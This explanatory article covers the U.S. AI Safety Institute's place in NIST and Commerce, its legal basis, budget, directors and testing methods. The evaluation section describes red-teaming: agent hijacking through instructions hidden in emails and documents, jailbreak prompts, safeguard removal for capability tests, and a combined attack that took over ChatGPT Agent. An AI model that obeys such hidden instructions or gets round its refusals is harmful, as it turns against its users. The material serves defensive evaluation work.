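# The U.S. AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce: its place in NIST and its relation to BIS, NTIA and the USPTO

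## The Commerce Department, NIST and the institute's three names

The U.S. AI Safety Institute is a federal office that tests artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous capabilities and helps write technical guidance on their security. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, which is part of the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

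Other offices in the same department work on AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on information policy, including AI. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) decides whether a person can patent an invention made with AI's help. The Secretary of Commerce oversees all of these offices, so it is easy to credit "Commerce" with a power that only one of them holds.

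### The department and its bureaus

The Department of Commerce is the cabinet department for business, trade and economic data. Its bureaus do work as different as running the census, forecasting the weather, promoting exports and collecting data for the national accounts. Congress gave most of them their powers in separate laws, and one bureau cannot use another's powers.

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its scientists maintain the country's reference measurements, and its cybersecurity guidelines are widely read outside the federal government. It does not regulate companies. Its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) worked on AI well before the institute existed and still does.

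BIS writes and enforces export controls, the rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who may receive them. NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and information policy and manages the federal government's use of radio frequencies. The USPTO examines patent applications and registers trademarks, and fees from applicants fund its work.

How much control the secretary of commerce has over each agency depends on the law that governs it. Congress gave the authority over exports to the secretary, and BIS exercises it on the secretary's behalf. An assistant secretary runs NTIA, and the director of NIST is also an under secretary of the department. The patent office has more independence. The patent statute subjects it to the secretary's "policy direction" but lets it manage itself and allocate its own budget.

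The secretary of commerce oversees the institute closely. When the institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test their models before release, NIST announced that it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. A small drafting change a month later also suggests the secretary's close involvement. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares a May draft of Executive Order 14409, on the security of advanced models, with the text that President Trump signed in June. The draft would have had officials consult the director of NIST, whereas the signed order has them consult the secretary of commerce "through" the director. In July, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the institute's acting director, as Bennet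 (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

### Measuring, setting standards, advising and compelling

Much of the confusion about the institute comes from failing to distinguish between four different things a government office can do about a technology.

The institute can evaluate AI models, which means putting them through structured tests and recording what they do. In one recent case, the company Scale AI worked with the institute to build DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran roughly 30 leading models on the test and found that they usually answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dangerous. This finding is worrying, but it does not oblige any developer to change anything. Scale's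 head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could go on building such tests, but the government would have to analyze the results and "ultimately make the policy decisions".

An office can also help set a standard, which is a technical specification that interested parties have agreed on. They usually do this in a private standards body, where engineers from industry do most of the drafting and NIST staff take part. Firms can choose whether to adopt a standard unless a law or contract requires it. A NIST guideline reflects less agreement because NIST publishes it under its own name without going through a standards body, though it commonly asks for public comments on a draft first.

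NTIA's job is to advise. Its staff can gather evidence, hold consultations and recommend that the president restrict a technology or leave it alone, but the president can ignore the advice.

An agency can compel people or companies only if Congress has given it the power by law. BIS has such a power over exports, so an exporter who ships a controlled chip without a license commits an offense and can face fines or prison. The USPTO's decisions have narrower legal force. A patent lets its owner sue others who use the invention, but the office cannot decide whether anyone may build or release an AI model.

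The institute tests AI models and contributes to guidelines and standards, but it cannot compel developers to act. Even its access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements. A bad test result can therefore lead to a restriction only if the developer voluntarily acts on it or another office uses its own legal power to do so.

### The founding and Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order can direct executive branch agencies to use their existing powers, but it cannot give them new ones. This order was unusually long, and it assigned more of the technical work to the Department of Commerce than to any other department.

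Gina Raimondo, then secretary of commerce, announced the institute two days later, on November 1, during the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park. The order does not mention an institute. Raimondo placed the new body inside NIST to lead the department's work on testing and safety, much of which the order had just assigned to NIST. The EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* dates the appointment of the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, to February 2024. That month Raimondo also launched a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups to work alongside it. By the wiki's count, the consortium had more than 280 members by December.

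Executive Order 14110 divided the department's AI work roughly along the lines of what each body could already do.

| Commerce body | Main AI tasks under Executive Order 14110 | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Write guidelines for developing AI safely, with a companion on generative AI to its existing risk framework, and guidelines for red-teaming (structured attempts to make a model fail or misbehave) | Guidelines; groundwork for measuring |
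| Secretary of commerce, with the work falling to BIS | Require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, their security and their red-team results; propose rules making cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models | Compelling |
| NTIA | Consult the public and report to the president on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download | Advising |
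| USPTO | Issue guidance to examiners and applicants on inventions made with AI; after consulting the Copyright Office, recommend executive actions on copyright to the president | Guidance on existing law; advising |

The only compulsory items went to the secretary of commerce. To require the reports from developers, Biden had to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information from industry for national defense. The institute got none of that power, so a developer could be required to report its red-team results to the department without having to give the institute anything.

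Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day of the inauguration, with an order titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which instructed officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy. The institute survived both orders. Its existence had never depended on the text of Biden's order, so the revocation removed much of its assigned work without abolishing it. Its future was unclear for the next four months.

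### The June 2025 statement

Howard Lutnick, Trump's secretary of commerce, settled the matter in a press statement. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* dates the announcement to June 3, 2025, and draws attention to the word that had gone. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the secretary complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. As a description of the institute this was off the mark, since it had never had the power to regulate anyone. The operative part of the statement is calmer. It makes the institute industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI, and gives it six duties:

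- to write guidelines and best practices on AI security with other parts of NIST, and to help industry, together with ITL, to develop voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
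- to assess what American and adversary systems can do, how far foreign systems have spread, and how the international competition stands;
- to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways of controlling a system or getting into it;
- to work on evaluations and evaluation methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
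- to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to work with ITL for American dominance of international AI standards.

Most of these duties are measurement work, and none of them compels a company to do anything. The word "unclassified" in the second duty is important because it allows other agencies to lead testing that depends on classified information. The last duty, arguing against foreign regulation, is unusual for a measurement laboratory because it is diplomacy on behalf of an industry whose products the institute also judges.

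Opinions differed on how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, spoke of "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", in a response that MacKenzie published as *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson was also asking lawmakers to give the institute enough resources and authority, so he had a reason to stress continuity. He was right about testing, since the voluntary agreements and the evaluations for cyber, biological and chemical risks carried over from the Biden years. But the purpose surrounding that work changed. Two of the six duties now concern foreign systems and the race with other countries, and the insistence on "demonstrable" risks steers the institute away from harms that are more speculative or harder to test for.

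Lutnick closed by saying that the institute would stay within NIST and would regularly work with other parts of NIST, including ITL, and with "other bureaus within the Department of Commerce, including BIS". He named no other bureau outside NIST, so NTIA and the USPTO are not mentioned. Naming BIS makes sense, since it decides what technology may go to China and has an obvious use for measurements of Chinese models. The word "including" leaves the list open, so the omission doesn't bar the institute from working with NTIA or the USPTO. But the secretary has publicly instructed the institute to work with BIS, while any dealings with the other two must rest on something else.

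### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its wider program, America's AI Action Plan, seven weeks later, on July 23. Trump's order of January 23, 2025, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), had given White House advisers 180 days to write a plan for sustaining American "global AI dominance". The White House site *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists the plan's three pillars as accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The plan recommends actions for federal agencies and by itself puts no duty on companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* describes the Commerce Department as central to the plan's aims on standards, intellectual property, export controls and the reliability of advanced systems. The plan makes the institute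 the lead for evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and gives it the task of studying Chinese models for signs of state censorship. It gives NTIA the task of promoting the use of open-weight models among smaller businesses. Other tasks involve more than one office. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a slide presentation of May 2026, quoted one that the plan assigns to NIST "including CAISI", which is to work with industry to bring AI into the standards and response frameworks for when systems fail. Raunak works at ITL and Cihon at the institute, so the two parts of NIST were sharing at least this task.

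### Super intelligence and the third name

The latest name originated in President Trump's objection to the word "artificial", which he told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) recounts this in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* and found no other consultation cited in the order that followed.

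Trump signed that order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29. Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording, and the order applies only as far as the law allows. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition of SI, which is whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code already defines as artificial intelligence. That section covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set for it, including a spam filter. The order does not require superintelligence in the sense used in Silicon Valley and the research literature, which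 is a hypothetical intellect that outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field.

Biden's 2023 order and Trump's January 2025 order had both used the definition of AI in the same section of the U.S. Code, so the legal meaning of the term has not changed under two presidents and the institute's three names. It could still change, because Trump gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute.

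Commerce applied the order quickly. NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by September 30, one day after the signing. The institute's new name was in use by October 28, when FedScoop called the institute "recently renamed". NIST gives no date for the change on the institute's page, but it almost certainly happened within those four weeks. The new name's abbreviation still includes "AI", which now stands for "Advancing Innovation".

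The duties did not change with the name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six that Lutnick announced in June 2025, in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". Lutnick had the institute work with the Information Technology Laboratory on standards, while the current page has it work with "NIST staff". That edit predates the third name, since a March 2026 copy of the page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, already has "NIST staff". The edit may reflect a looser tie to the laboratory or only tidier prose.

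Both vocabularies remain in use. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an internal cable extends the new term to emails, speeches and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records. NIST's news listings show a similar split by date. The April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro is still credited to CAISI, while a draft on "SI-Driven Uplift", open for comment until February 2027, is credited to CAISSI. The order does not bind anyone outside the executive branch. Governor Gavin Newsom has instructed California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicts that from next year Congress will reserve "SI" for systems at or near the level the word normally implies.

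## The institute's legal basis, money and staff

Congress has not passed a law establishing the institute. Gina Raimondo founded it by announcement in 2023, and Howard Lutnick remade it by press statement in 2025. Both relied on general powers that Congress had already given to NIST and the secretary of commerce. The institute has no powers of its own, so it may do only what NIST may do.

### The laws behind it

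NIST's powers go back to its founding act of 1901, which Congress has amended many times. The act assigns NIST's functions to the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director, so a secretary can create an office inside NIST, rename it or change its duties without asking Congress. These functions involve little compulsion. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* lists among NIST's legal authorities a law on product standards under which NIST may "request" that manufacturers take part.

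Congress gave NIST specific duties on AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, and added a section to NIST's founding act. The section, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, opens with a list of things that "the Institute" shall do. "The Institute" here means NIST, not the AI Safety Institute, which was set up almost three years after the law passed.

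The section requires NIST to advance standards and guidelines for AI, support a framework for reducing its risks, and take part in the work of standards bodies. The director may also pay for research on benchmarks and on how well AI systems withstand attacks, publish data sets, and sign contracts and research agreements. A 2022 amendment lets the director set up testbeds, which are controlled environments for trying out a technology, including ones that examine how AI systems fail or come under attack. The testbed provision, which is optional, is the closest the law comes to describing what the institute does with AI models.

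The 2022 amendment was part of the CHIPS and Science Act, which also added a provision to the U.S. Code requiring the director to continue the activities of the 2020 act. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists only two acts of Congress, the 2020 act and the CHIPS and Science Act, along with executive orders and the AI Action Plan. In March 2026 NIST (2026) told its outside advisory committee that more than 25 of the plan's 90-odd recommended actions name NIST. The plan gave NIST and the institute more work but no new legal powers.

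### What the institute may and may not do

The institute depends most on its power to sign agreements. Its agreements with AI developers are memoranda of understanding, which state in writing what each side intends to do. According to NIST's March presentation, these give the institute privileged access to models before and after release, and the two sides share test results in confidence. The companies also waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break a model's safeguards. The waiver shows how weak the institute's legal position is, since the institute needs a company's permission even to attack a product already on sale.

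The institute mostly uses cooperative research and development agreements with other partners. These allow a federal laboratory and an outside body to pool staff, equipment and data, but the laboratory may not pay its partner. NIST listed the testing group METR, Scale AI, the research organization RAND and several universities among the partners. More than 290 organizations had signed such an agreement by joining its AI consortium.

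The institute may also publish its findings, and it needs no one's consent to test and report on a model that anyone can download. This is one reason so many of its public evaluations concern Chinese open-weight models. The promise of confidentiality limits what it can say about unreleased American models.

The institute cannot subpoena a new model, and a developer that refuses to hand one over breaks no law. If that happens, the institute's staff can do little except wait for the release and then test the model as customers. If they test a model early and the results are alarming, they cannot delay the release, because no federal law requires a developer to get approval first. The institute also cannot fine a company for ignoring its findings. Even the risk framework that Congress told NIST to write had to be voluntary, and the framework could not require the use of particular products.

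NIST can hold stronger powers. After the World Trade Center collapsed, Congress let it subpoena witnesses and evidence when it investigates building failures, but has not given it a similar power over AI.

### The chain of command

The institute's director reports to the director of NIST, who is also an under secretary and so reports directly to the secretary of commerce. The president appoints NIST's director with the Senate's consent. No law creates the post of institute director, so whoever holds it needs no Senate vote, has no fixed term and has no more protection against dismissal than other federal employees.

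Arvind Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, has held both posts below the secretary, including that of NIST director, since July 2026 (NIST, 2026). The institute still formally reports to the secretary through him, but its officials have recently been reporting informally to the White House as well.

News reports disagree about where the institute sits. An Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) calls it "a Commerce Department unit", which is true but leaves out NIST. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) places it within NIST. In a June letter to two White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) described it as a "relatively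 new component" of NIST.

The institute is part of NIST. NIST issued the institute's latest draft guidance under the name "NIST CAISSI", and in its March presentation it showed the institute beside the Information Technology Laboratory as one of its own AI programs. A House Science Committee bill (2026) would let the secretary study whether to make the institute an agency of the department, which implies that it isn't one already. According to the Associated Press story, the institute's acting director is the head of its "parent institute", which is NIST.

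"Independent" may loosely mean that the institute is separate from NIST's laboratories. It has its own director and chief of staff and is not part of the Information Technology Laboratory, but it is not independent of the secretary of commerce.

### Money

Congress first authorizes a sum, which is permission to provide money later, and then appropriates money, usually for one fiscal year at a time. A fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year. The 2020 act authorized $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025. The section that did so authorized nothing for later years, and none of the money was specifically for the institute.

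| Fiscal year | The institute | NIST's AI work as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million, its first budget | $85.2 million authorized |
| 2025 | No new figure | $93.7 million authorized; NIST requested an extra $47.7 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | At least $55 million appropriated |

The 2024 figure comes from the EA Crux Project, which dates it to March of that year. The extra $47.7 million was for research, standards and testing across NIST. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged Congress to grant it in full and called NIST "chronically underfunded". Congress instead passed a continuing resolution for all of fiscal 2025, a law that broadly extends the previous year's funding without setting new priorities.

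The institute's fiscal 2026 funding is easy to misreport because the spending bill itself gives no figure for it. The bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST a single sum of $1,249,239,000 for research and services, about a third of which is for local projects chosen by members of Congress.

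The institute's figure is in the explanatory statement, in which the appropriations committees set out how they expect agencies to spend the money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement. NIST is to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on its continuing AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" on expanding its AI work through the institute. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend less on the institute, or nothing, without going against that line.

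The minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole was $55 million, and the institute's share was at most $10 million, the same as its first budget. Some reports confuse the two figures. Cummings (2026), for example, wrote in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* that the institute had just received $55 million, "its largest funding allocation in history".

The $10 million may not be the institute's full cost. The committees wrote that the money was to "expand" NIST's work through the institute, which seems to leave NIST free to also support the institute from its general research money. Partners also do some of the work at their own expense. But the institute is very small, since $10 million is less than 1% of what Congress gave NIST for research and services that year.

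The institute is also small compared with the British AI Security Institute, which was announced at the same summit in November 2023. The Associated Press put the American institute's allocation in November 2026 at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which would make the British figure roughly $80 million. The British institute was also set up inside a ministry and without its own statute, so the difference in funding comes from what the two governments chose to spend, and a statute alone would not close the gap.

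Few people in Washington defend the institute's current funding. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, has also asked for it to get more money. One of the bills to write the institute into law would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027, which its sponsor called "insufficient". Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

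### Staff and directors

NIST's page on the institute gives no staff count, and the Associated Press describes it only as "tiny". If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, the institute's $10 million budget covers 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Staff on loan or paid from other NIST funds could raise the number. The British institute has reported more than 100 technical staff.

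The think tank IFP, which wants the institute to have more resources, argues that a shortage of experts already affects what policymakers learn. It says briefings on AI are infrequent and tend to be "high-level and sanitized", and that some questions go unanswered because nobody has the resources to work on them. One question it cites is whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

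The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. The institute then had no director, and its future was unclear. That month the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are recently hired or promoted and have fewer job protections. Many of the institute's staff were in that group because it was barely a year old. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people.

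In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute, and dropped him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had already started the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote that Burns was "ousted just four days into his tenure" (Khanna, 2026). The Associated Press also reported that the director was hired and then fired. The two versions may describe the same few days, with the department treating Burns as a candidate and critics treating him as the director.

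The reason is less certain. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the Pentagon. A department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

The replacement was Chris Fall, who was already a senior adviser to the department's deputy secretary. Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and then spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, according to Bennet. He had long experience managing government science, whereas Burns had worked on AI models at the companies that build them.

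Fall resigned in July, after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a department official as saying that the appointment was always temporary and that Raman had been looking at candidates for several weeks. Khanna's letter cites press reports that the White House forced Fall out, though it also says that Fall "resigned". The department has not confirmed that the White House was involved. In July it expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but had not done so by November 8.

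Raman also runs the rest of NIST, including laboratories unrelated to AI. He is an engineer and can sign the institute's documents, but an acting director with a much larger job will find it hard to recruit specialists or argue for a bigger budget.

### If a secretary wanted to close it

No law established the institute, so a secretary of commerce could abolish it overnight by telling the director of NIST to stop the testing and close the office. Lutnick used the same authority to remake the institute with only a Commerce Department press statement.

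Without the institute, NIST would still have its duties under the 2020 act, including supporting AI standards and guidelines, which the Information Technology Laboratory could do. It would not have to keep testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities, because Congress made that kind of work optional. The agreements with developers would be of little help, since a memorandum of understanding gives neither side much to enforce in court. NIST could move the agreements to another office, but a company that had agreed to work with the institute's specialists might not want to continue with someone else.

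The staff and budget would take longer to deal with. Federal rules generally require 60 days' notice before an agency lays employees off. Federal Budget IQ lists further conditions that Congress attached to the fiscal 2026 money. Agencies must give 45 days' notice of layoffs, may not reorganize except as the act provides, and need the appropriations committees' approval before cutting any program listed in the explanatory statement. That statement names the institute, so the committees would have good grounds to object.

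It is doubtful how far those conditions would hold. They come partly from the explanatory statement, which courts do not usually treat as binding law, and they were set for the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026. Congress usually repeats such conditions from year to year, and it can cut the next budget of a department that ignores them. But the secretary could avoid most of the argument by keeping the institute formally open while moving its staff to other work in NIST and ending the tests.

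Congress wrote the Minority Business Development Agency, a Commerce body that helps minority-owned firms, into law in 2021. In March 2025 Trump ordered officials to reduce the agency to the minimum the law required. A group of states sued, and in May a federal judge blocked the dismantling, ruling that the administration could not undo what Congress had ordered. The agency received $50 million in the fiscal 2026 bill. If a secretary closed the institute, the states would have no comparable law on which to base a suit.

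## Evaluation: how the institute tests AI models

Testing AI models is the institute's main work. In an evaluation, testers choose a set of tasks, decide how to score them, run the model under recorded conditions and compare its results with those of other models. A reusable set of tasks is called a benchmark. The institute's staff mostly measure how capable a model is, how easily an attacker can turn it against its own user, and how readily it helps someone who wants to do harm.

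### The agreements with developers

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI became the first developers to agree to testing before release, each signing a memorandum of understanding with the institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

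NIST presented both memoranda as building on Biden's executive order on AI, but they outlasted it. The institute had renegotiated them by May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed that month also cover joint research and testing before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

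In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft said it had agreed to work with NIST on adversarial testing, which means probing a system for unexpected behavior and ways to misuse it, and to help develop shared datasets and procedures. At the same time, it signed an agreement with the British institute that also covers research on how chatbots affect people who use them in sensitive situations. Microsoft's description of the American agreement does not mention such research.

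Meta still had no agreement in late June 2026, when the White House publicly called on it to submit its models, as Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

Developers have their own reasons to sign. Microsoft said that testing for national security risks needs expertise that only governments have. The institute's staff also find flaws that a company would rather fix without publicity. In 2025 they discovered two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining these with another attack, they could take control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

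### Choosing the risks

President Biden defined much of the institute's role in testing in a national security memorandum of October 24, 2024. It made the institute the government's main point of contact for AI developers on voluntary testing, and directed it to try, within 180 days, to test at least two advanced models before their release. The institute was to assess whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or could act harmfully on their own. The memorandum assigned nuclear and radiological risks to the Department of Energy, and classified testing of cyber capabilities to the National Security Agency.

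Lutnick again made the institute the contact point in June 2025, so that role no longer depends on Biden's memorandum. The institute also still tests for the same risks. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025, lists cyber, chemistry and biology as the areas for capability testing. In cyber, the staff test whether a model can find security flaws and write exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. In biology, they test skills such as predicting and designing the molecules found in living things. According to the notice, the AI Action Plan gave the institute seventeen tasks.

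The institute is too small to employ experts on every kind of weapon, so in November 2024 it set up a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). It convenes the group, whose members come from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Specialists from other agencies can take part in evaluations and regularly comment on the work, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement. For example, a chemist from a national laboratory could judge whether a model's answer about a toxic compound would work in practice. TRAINS also gives the institute access to secure facilities.

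### One evaluation from start to finish

The institute's tests of unreleased American models are confidential, so its reports on Chinese models best show how it tests models. One of the most useful is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026.

The staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and ran it on their own cloud servers. They warned that Z.ai's online service, which they did not use, might give different results, especially on security. To check that their copy worked properly, they reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published.

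They then ran tests in several fields. The main cyber test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. There are 16 possible milestones for each flaw, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the percentage of available milestones the model reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

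The institute builds some of its own benchmarks because developers can train their models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. GLM-5.2 came within 6 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, but trailed it by 36 points on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. Training on public questions may explain some of this difference, but so may the different skills the two tests measure.

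The next step was to combine the scores. The institute uses a method based on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* explains the version it uses. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

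pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The staff find the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, then convert the capabilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

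By this measure GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The institute concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released.

The staff also tested the model's security. AI agents, models that use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out tasks, can follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material they read. NIST calls this agent hijacking. In the institute's private test, the model works in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain such instructions. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The staff then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than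 the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

Tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. The model refused most of the 30 plainly malicious cyber requests the staff sent, both with and without a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused to help build an exploit in ten ExploitBench tasks that stated no malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The biology test measured whether the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

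To measure the American models' capability, the institute switched off the safeguards that companies add, because refusals would make the models look less capable than they are. It tested the safeguards themselves on the versions available to the public. CAISI also warned that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, so even a model that does well on these tests offers limited protection against a skilled attacker.

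The GLM-5.2 results became public on July 17, nine days after the date on the report. Results for an unreleased American model go to the developer and to officials, and the public usually learns nothing about them. According to NIST, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. It had published only a handful of reports on named models, so outsiders cannot tell how often its findings have led a developer to change or delay a model.

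### The joint tests of 2024

The institute was more open about American models in its first year. In April 2024 the United States and Britain agreed to develop AI tests together. Their institutes planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. They later tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute, AISI, lists the reports on both tests among its publications.

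The two teams tested biological knowledge, cyber skills and the ability to write software and do AI research. For the Anthropic model, they also tested the safeguards. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. Both reports came out a few weeks after the models, too late to help customers decide whether to use the models on the first day. But they let outside researchers see what government testers had done and found. NIST's list of the institute's publications shows no similar report on an American model since then.

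### The DeepSeek study of September 2025

The AI Action Plan required the institute to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. The first report, published on September 30, 2025, covered DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had attracted worldwide attention that January. The institute compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

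NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini.
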